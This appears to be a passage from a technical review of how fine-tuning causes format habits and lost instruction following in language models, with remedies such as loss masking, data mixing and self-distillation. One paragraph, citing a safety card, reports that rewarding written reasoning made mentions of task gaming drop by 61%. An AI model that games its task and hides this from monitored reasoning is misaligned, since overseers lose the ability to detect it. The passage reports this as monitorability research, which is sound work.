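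Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped writing traces for chemistry questions while their accuracy on those questions rose to between 50% and 57%, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the change. Nemotron still kept nearly all its traces on GSM8K, so it had evidently learned to leave them out when a question resembled the training data and had not lost the ability to write them. A model trained on "Step X" solutions might likewise write headings for mathematics and drop them elsewhere, so a developer should test for them on the kind of problem used in training.

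The remedy was to keep the empty block in the examples but leave its tokens out of the loss. If $M$ is the set of positions in the block, the loss on an example becomes

$$-\sum_{t \notin M} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

so training no longer rewards the model directly for an empty trace. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B then kept most of their traces on GSM8K and on programming tasks, and many more on chemistry. Llama-R1-8B kept 62% on chemistry, compared with 0% in its default format, though its accuracy on GSM8K fell.

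After traces written by GPT-5-mini were added to the training data, Llama wrote valid traces almost every time, but Olmo did so on only 22% of GSM8K problems. Most of Olmo's traces were incomplete, and on GSM8K most of the incomplete ones stopped before reaching the token limit. Traces from a teacher model can therefore harm a model that already has its own way of reasoning.

A developer could apply the same masking to "Step X" headings, which a program can easily find. The model would still read the headings during training, but the loss would not train it to write them. Masking goes further than the reweighting methods described earlier, which reduce the weight of format tokens without removing it. However, the model would still learn to write the text of each step with a heading before it. In use, it might not write that heading, and no experiment here shows how much that matters.

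### Supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning

*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* compared each model before and after SFT, with no other training in between, so the loss of traces it found must come from SFT. The drop in response compliance that Puerto and colleagues found with a single adapter must also come from SFT, for the same reason.

It is harder to explain why models score low on ReasonIF before any further fine-tuning. Kwon and colleagues suspect large-scale reinforcement learning that pays little attention to the trace, but they didn't test this. One of their six models, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, learned to write traces through SFT on R1's outputs, without reinforcement learning of its own. It also followed instructions far less often in the trace than in the response. SFT can therefore pass the weakness on to a student, even if reinforcement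 learning first produced it in the teacher. SFT on edited traces reduces the weakness, but that is little evidence of where it came from, since extra training can correct a fault whatever caused it.

The Decoder reported that control over traces fell as models received more reinforcement learning. But *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., November 2026) found that reinforcement learning can increase control, as can training on model-generated data. A reward that depends only on the answer doesn't directly favor either result, so the effect may depend on which kinds of reasoning happen to succeed in a particular training run.

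When the reward does depend on the trace, training can change the trace's wording a great deal. Cheng quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run where the model's written reasoning affected the reward. Terms related to gaming the task became 61% less frequent. In a comparable run where the reasoning did not affect the reward, mentions of such behaviour stayed roughly constant.

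## Mixing in other data and training on the model's own outputs

Most of the remedies above change the prompts or the loss but keep the teacher's solutions. A developer can also change the solutions, by mixing in examples in other formats or having the student model write its own.

### How a mixture holds a format back

When every example opens with "Step", every example pushes the probability of "Step" up. An example that opens differently pushes it down. If $p$ is the current probability, the upward push has size $1-p$ and the downward push has size $p$. Suppose that a share $q$ of the examples open differently and that nothing in the prompt tells the model which opening to expect. The pushes then balance when

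$$(1-q)(1-p) = q\,p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-q .$$

The model learns to write headings about as often as its training data do. In the log-odds example, if 5% of the solutions had no headings, the log-odds of "Step" would be 2.9 instead of 7. A request for one sentence, which lowers the log-odds by 5, would then leave an 11% chance of a heading instead of 88%. If half the solutions had no headings, the chance would be 0.7%. But this assumes that the request keeps its full effect, and training on data without any requests does nothing to preserve that effect.

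If the prompt does reveal which opening to expect, the model can learn both without compromise. This is why the kind of data in the mixture matters:

- General instruction data, such as chats and summaries, have prompts that look nothing like mathematics problems. They oppose a habit that spreads to every prompt, but the model can still learn to write headings whenever it sees an equation.
- Style mixing gives the same kind of problem in several formats with no instruction to choose between them. It makes the model less certain of any one layout without teaching it to take the layout from the user.
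- Examples whose format follows a stated instruction supply the missing cue. This is prompt diversity, as in the Sokoban experiments.

### Mixing in unrelated tasks

In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training*, Reynolds (2025) tested several mixing ratios on Flan-T5-Base, a 250-million-parameter model. The two tasks were solving short linear equations and language inference, which means judging whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither.

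| Training data | Equations | Language inference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 81.0% |
| Equations only | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Equations and inference, 1:1 | 12.0% | 86.2% |
| 3:1 | 11.7% | 85.6% |
| 7:1 | 11.7% | 84.5% |
| 15:1 | 11.7% | 83.8% |
| Inference only | 1.6% | 86.9% |

Mixing in one inference example for every 15 equations was enough to prevent the collapse. Each mixed run still covered all the equations three times, so this mixture lengthened training by only about 7%, while the even mixture doubled it.

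The experiment measures whether a model forgets a task, not whether it keeps a layout, though format may still have played a part. Guessing among three labels would score about 33%, so a model that scored 16.5% was probably often writing something other than a label, much as mT5 answered trivia questions with "True". Reynolds gives no breakdown of the wrong answers. The mixed runs included training on the tested task, so they can't show whether mixing protects abilities outside the mixture. Each condition had only one run, and the model solved few equations in any of them.

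Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* did measure instruction following. Training Qwen3-8B on internal company documents lowered its IFEval score from 85% to 45%. The team then replaced 30% of the documents with chats, using prompts from Tulu 3, a public instruction dataset, and responses that Qwen3-8B had written before the training. With this mix, IFEval fell only to 79%, but the score on questions about the documents was 36% instead of 43%. Responses from Qwen3-8B preserved its chat abilities better than responses from the larger Qwen3-32B did.

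Most IFEval prompts don't involve mathematics, so a model trained on a similar mixture with "Step X" solutions might keep its IFEval score but still write step headings when a user adds "in one sentence" to a math problem.

### Examples that obey a stated format

Hui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DecIF*, had a language model generate examples that each state a format and follow it. The model invents a topic, a request and a realistic scenario, then adds one to five constraints from a list of 30 types. These include a set number of sentences, paragraphs or bullets, a required opening and a ban on commas. After writing a response, the model breaks the instruction into yes-or-no questions, and the program keeps the response only if every answer is yes.

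Hui and colleagues trained the base model Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 of these examples, with responses from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The trained model satisfied every constraint on 71.0% of IFEval prompts, compared with 39.0% after training on 10,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Most of the 30 constraint types in the new data come from IFEval, so that test favours the new data. The gap was smaller on FollowBench, which tests other kinds of constraint (48.3% against 40.5%).

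The team also tried adding long reasoning traces to the responses, this time from Qwen3-32B. For three Qwen3 base models, the IFEval scores with and without traces differed by less than a point. But by the third turn of a conversation, the models trained with traces scored 4 to 8 points lower on instruction following. Training on long reasoning therefore need not reduce instruction following much on single requests, if the examples contain instructions to follow.

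Developers already use such data. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an open reasoning model, lists instructions with constraints as one of seven categories in the model's SFT data. None of the 30 constraint types in *DecIF* bans numbered headings, but a developer could add that ban to mathematics problems.

### Style mixing compared with the model's own solutions

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, tested style mixing directly. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on competition-style problems with four kinds of response. One had only the final answer. Another had plausible reasoning that GPT-4o wrote after seeing the correct answer. A half-and-half mixture combined responses with and without reasoning under one prompt template, leaving the reasoning block empty where there was none.

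For the fourth kind, the team trained each model with reinforcement learning, had it solve the problems and kept the correct solutions. They then fine-tuned the original model on those solutions. The table gives percentages for the 3B model, then the 7B model.

| Training responses | New problems | GSM8K | MATH500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 / 32.1 | 84.1 / 90.1 | 42.4 / 66.6 | 71.6 / 80.6 |
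| Answers only | 23.4 / 30.3 | 15.1 / 21.8 | 19.4 / 26.4 | 64.0 / 57.2 |
| GPT-4o's reasoning | 35.4 / 45.0 | 79.9 / 85.8 | 50.8 / 57.2 | 68.0 / 64.4 |
| Even mixture | 32.3 / 40.6 | 77.9 / 72.7 | 50.6 / 54.2 | 72.8 / 73.3 |
| Model's own reasoning | 37.8 / 53.4 | 83.0 / 90.3 | 54.4 / 66.4 | 72.7 / 80.0 |

Training on the model's own solutions gave the best results on all three mathematics tests, even though those solutions had one fixed format. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding styles does little to prevent forgetting and that the data should match what the model would write anyway.

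Their IFEval results fit this conclusion less well. At both sizes, models trained on the mixture scored higher than those trained on GPT-4o's reasoning or on bare answers. At 3B, the mixture did as well as the model's own reasoning, and at 7B, models trained on it lost about half as much as those trained on GPT-4o's reasoning. The 7B training run on the mixture had half as many steps as the one on GPT-4o's reasoning, which may explain part of its advantage, but the two 3B runs were equally long. Style mixing may therefore protect instruction following somewhat even where it doesn't protect mathematics.

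The same team trained vision models to solve jigsaw puzzles, where the answer is a list of nine numbers. They then asked the models to locate objects in photographs, where the expected output is a labelled box in JSON. The 3B model's score on one object-location test fell from 88.8% to 6.1% after it was trained on puzzle answers without reasoning. Models trained this way often returned a bare list of numbers, as they had for the puzzles.

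Mixing in other data did not help here. After training on the mixture, the 3B model scored 74.0%, about the same as after training on GPT-4o's reasoning alone (74.2%). The 7B model scored 26.5%, lower than after training on answers only (32.9%) or on GPT-4o's reasoning (52.5%). After training on their own reasoning, the two models scored 84.6% and 81.4%. These scores combine format errors with location errors, so they don't measure how often a model trained on the mixture used the wrong format.

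### Mixed and sequential training

A model trained on two styles, with no cue for which to use, may switch between them unpredictably. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026) saw this in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, as described in *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* They trained one copy on 152,000 long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-V3.2, another on 421,000 short solutions from a mathematics forum and then the traces, and a third on both together. Each copy then went through the same reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. The table shows each copy's average score on six sets of competition problems.

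| Supervised fine-tuning | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Traces only | 48.9% | 59.0% |
| Solutions, then traces | 48.5% | 51.7% |
| Both together | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The mixed model started far behind because it sometimes skipped the reasoning entirely and formatted its final answers inconsistently. Reinforcement learning quickly restored a consistent format, and the model then overtook the others. On 100 of the forum problems from training, it scored 68.6% after reinforcement learning, against 59.2% for the model trained in sequence. This suggests that the later traces had overwritten part of what the sequentially trained model learned earlier.

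The results are less encouraging for preventing unwanted headings. The last stage set the format in sequential training. Reinforcement learning after mixed training replaced two formats with one, so it might also undo a deliberate mix of layouts. Tang, Fang and colleagues tried only one mixing ratio and didn't test instruction following.

### Why a model's own text changes it less

Zhang and colleagues explain their results by how probable the training text already was under the original models. They measured this with perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. GPT-4o's reasoning had a much higher perplexity than the solutions from the model's own reinforcement learning.

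One reason this matters is that tokens the model already finds probable contribute little gradient, so probable text tends to change the model less.

Zhang and colleagues add an argument about the direction of the change. Let $u$ be a training text and $v$ a text that represents an old ability. After one small step of size $\eta$ on $u$, the log-probability of $v$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta \log p_\theta(v) \approx \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(v)\cdot\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(u).$$

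The right-hand side is symmetric in $u$ and $v$, so training on $u$ has the same effect on $v$, helpful or harmful, as training on $v$ would have on $u$. So if learning the old abilities made $u$ probable, training on $u$ should support those abilities.

The formula holds for a single small step. The rest of the argument depends on the assumptions that low perplexity reflects help from the old abilities and that the influence of one text on another has stayed roughly constant since pretraining. The measurements are consistent with the argument, since the perplexity of old mathematical text stayed much more stable when the models trained on their own solutions than when they trained on GPT-4o's reasoning.

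This account also predicts that training a model on its own outputs will preserve its habits, good or bad, including how often it uses headings. In the log-odds example, the original model opens with "Step" 27% of the time. If it writes its own training solutions under the ordinary prompt, about 27% of them will open that way, and by $p = 1-q$ the model will stay at 27%. A model that already opens with "Step" 95% of the time will stay at 95%.

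If the prompt used to collect the solutions asks for "Step 1:" headings and the training examples leave that request out, the model will learn to use the headings without being asked, even though it wrote the solutions itself.

Self-generated data can take a lot of compute to produce. Reinforcement learning for the 7B mathematics model took 96 GPU-hours, compared with about 2.5 for fine-tuning on the resulting data. But a shorter run can be enough. In the jigsaw experiment, the team stopped reinforcement learning after one pass through the data, when the model still solved fewer than 5% of the puzzles, and attached the correct answers to its reasoning. Fine-tuning on this data preserved old abilities about as well as using data from the full run.

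### Self-distillation

Once training changes a model, a fixed set of its earlier outputs no longer represents what it would write. Thinking Machines found that even SFT on Qwen3-32B's own outputs lowered its IFEval score. On-policy methods avoid this problem by sampling new responses from the current model throughout training. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model then scores every token in those responses.

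Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the problem $x$ and an example solution $c$, while the student sees only $x$. In simplified form, training minimizes

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, c)\big),$$

which measures how far the student's distribution of responses is from the teacher's. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems without the examples and all of them with the examples. Showing it an example also moved its output distribution only about half as far from the original as SFT did (0.68 against 1.26 nats, the unit of this measure).

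The teacher's prompt includes the example and a request for "a response of your own". That wording discourages direct copying, but a teacher given a numbered solution might still number its own, and the student would learn the headings from it.

*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with SFT and with its own variant. In the variant, the teacher also sees the example solution, but the student learns the teacher's probabilities along the text of that solution instead of writing a response. The table gives IFEval scores after training on tool use.

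| Model | Before training | SFT | Shenfeld's method | Zhu's variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 53.3% | 40.3% | 41.2% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 41.1% | 29.2% | 33.4% | 25.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 54.0% | 46.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 40.8% | 33.1% | 17.1% | 32.2% |

Self-distillation on the student's own responses preserved instruction following better than SFT in three models, but severely damaged it in the fourth. Its best result was with Llama, but Llama's accuracy on tool use fell from 52.6% to 35.1%, while SFT raised it to 66.0%. Zhu and colleagues' variant often learned the new task better than SFT but scored below it on IFEval in three of the four models. Softer targets apparently don't protect instruction following when the model trains on text it didn't write.

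Other results are more favourable. *SeOPD* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems through self-distillation, and its IFEval score fell only from 85.0% to 84.6% with thinking on and from 83.1% to 81.5% with it off. In *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026), a model's score started at 82.5% and ended between 80.5% and 83.8% after training on three different tasks. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) compared on-policy training with SFT on successful outputs from the same self-teacher. SFT caused more forgetting on a group of tests that included IFEval, so generating fresh responses during training seems to help beyond having the model write its own data.

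On-policy training still causes some forgetting. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions and found that its average score on six general tests fell by about 6.6 points with supervised fine-tuning, 4.5 with on-policy self-distillation and 1.4 with a method that lets the teacher write some of the tokens. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that on-policy distillation works only if the teacher and student reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities that are new to the student. The model from before fine-tuning might meet both conditions as a teacher for removing a heading habit, since it reasons similarly and still drops headings on request.

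### Reinforcement learning as a repair

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers did not restore instruction following on MathIF after SFT. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, added a reward for obeying constraints. They attached up to five constraints to each of 3,000 instructions, one at a time, so the model could train on easier versions first. A program checks 23 types of constraint, such as JSON format.

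Checking another 25 types of constraint, such as writing in a given author's style, requires judgment. For these the team trained a small classifier on the model's own responses, so the method needs no stronger model. The classifier learned from responses to the same instruction with and without a constraint, which served as examples of obeying and not obeying it. The reward is the average score over all the constraints. The training data also contain mathematics and science questions, with a reward for correct answers.

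| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3% | 58.8% |
| Qwen 7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 61.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-8B distilled from a later R1 | 79.7% | 87.1% |

The 7B model's average on six reasoning and knowledge tests stayed at 52.0%, though its scores on two years of AIME problems fell by 1.3 and 2.7 points. On ComplexBench, whose constraints differ from those in training, its score rose from 55.2% to 60.7%. Without the easier versions, it reached only 67.7% on IFEval.

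A program can check for "Step X" headings, so a developer could add that check to the reward. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes shows. In the log-odds example, the fully trained model obeys a request for one sentence 12% of the time, so eight attempts have a 64% chance of including at least one success. After a long trace it obeys 0.2% of the time, and that chance falls to under 2%. A model that obeys this rarely would first need SFT on some compliant examples.

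### The remedies compared

The table lists remedies applied during training first and those applied during use last. Few of the experiments on these remedies tested layout itself.

| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence on format | Cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removable soft prompt (ProMoT) | Stores the format outside the model | Strong for one-word answers and output language | About six times the training steps | The prompt absorbs only part of the format |
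| Token reweighting | Gives boilerplate less weight in the loss | A few examples with cleaner output | A brief extra training run to find the boilerplate | The model learns the layout anyway |
| Leaving format tokens out of the loss | Stops direct training on those tokens | Preserved many reasoning traces; no test on headings | Very low | The surrounding text still depends on the headings |
| Limits on change (LoRA, penalties) | Keeps the model closer to its original state | Partial success with renamed moves in Sokoban | Lower accuracy on the new task | The small change that remains is mostly style |
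| Prompt diversity | Makes the response depend on the instruction | Success with renamed moves rose from 0% to at least 84%; large IFEval gains | Compliant responses in many formats | The instructions are too alike |
| Inoculation prompting | Ties the format to an explicit request | Suppressed capitals and Spanish | Very low | A user's request repeats words from the training prompt |
| Inoculation adapter | Ties the unwanted trait to a removable adapter | Fewer and weaker returns of the trait | An extra adapter to train | The model also learns less of the wanted trait |
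| Format flag | Gives the layout its own switch | Precise control of a trait by password | Labelled examples of each layout | The user asks in ordinary words |
| General instruction data | Opposes habits that spread to all prompts | IFEval of 79% instead of 45% after training on documents | Longer training or less new knowledge | The habit appears only in mathematics |
| Style mixing | Makes the model less certain of one layout | Better IFEval scores, but no protection for object-location output | A second set of responses | The model switches layouts unpredictably |
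| Self-generated data | Trains on text the model already finds probable | IFEval almost unchanged | Sampling, sometimes after reinforcement learning | The model, or the prompt that collected the data, already favours headings |
| On-policy self-distillation | Trains on fresh responses from the current model | IFEval results from almost no loss to a loss of 24 points | New responses throughout training | The teacher copies the example's layout |
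| Reinforcement learning for constraints | Rewards compliance directly | IFEval gains of 7 to 17 points | Many attempts per prompt, plus checkers | The model almost never complies |
| Fine-tuning on edited traces | Teaches the model to obey rules for its trace | Trace compliance rose from 11% to 44% | Accuracy fell by 9 points | Compliance in the final response drops |
| Rewriting by the parent model | Has the original model write the final answer | MathIF compliance rose from 21% to 46% | A second model for every request | A small parent model omits requested content |
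| Repeating the instruction | Makes the request closer and more prominent | Qwen3-32B's MathIF compliance rose from 44% to 59% | Fewer correct answers | The habit outweighs the repeated request too |
| Skipping unhelpful reasoning | Uses a classifier to decide when to reason | Higher IFEval scores than always reasoning first | A classifier for each model | The habit doesn't depend on long reasoning |
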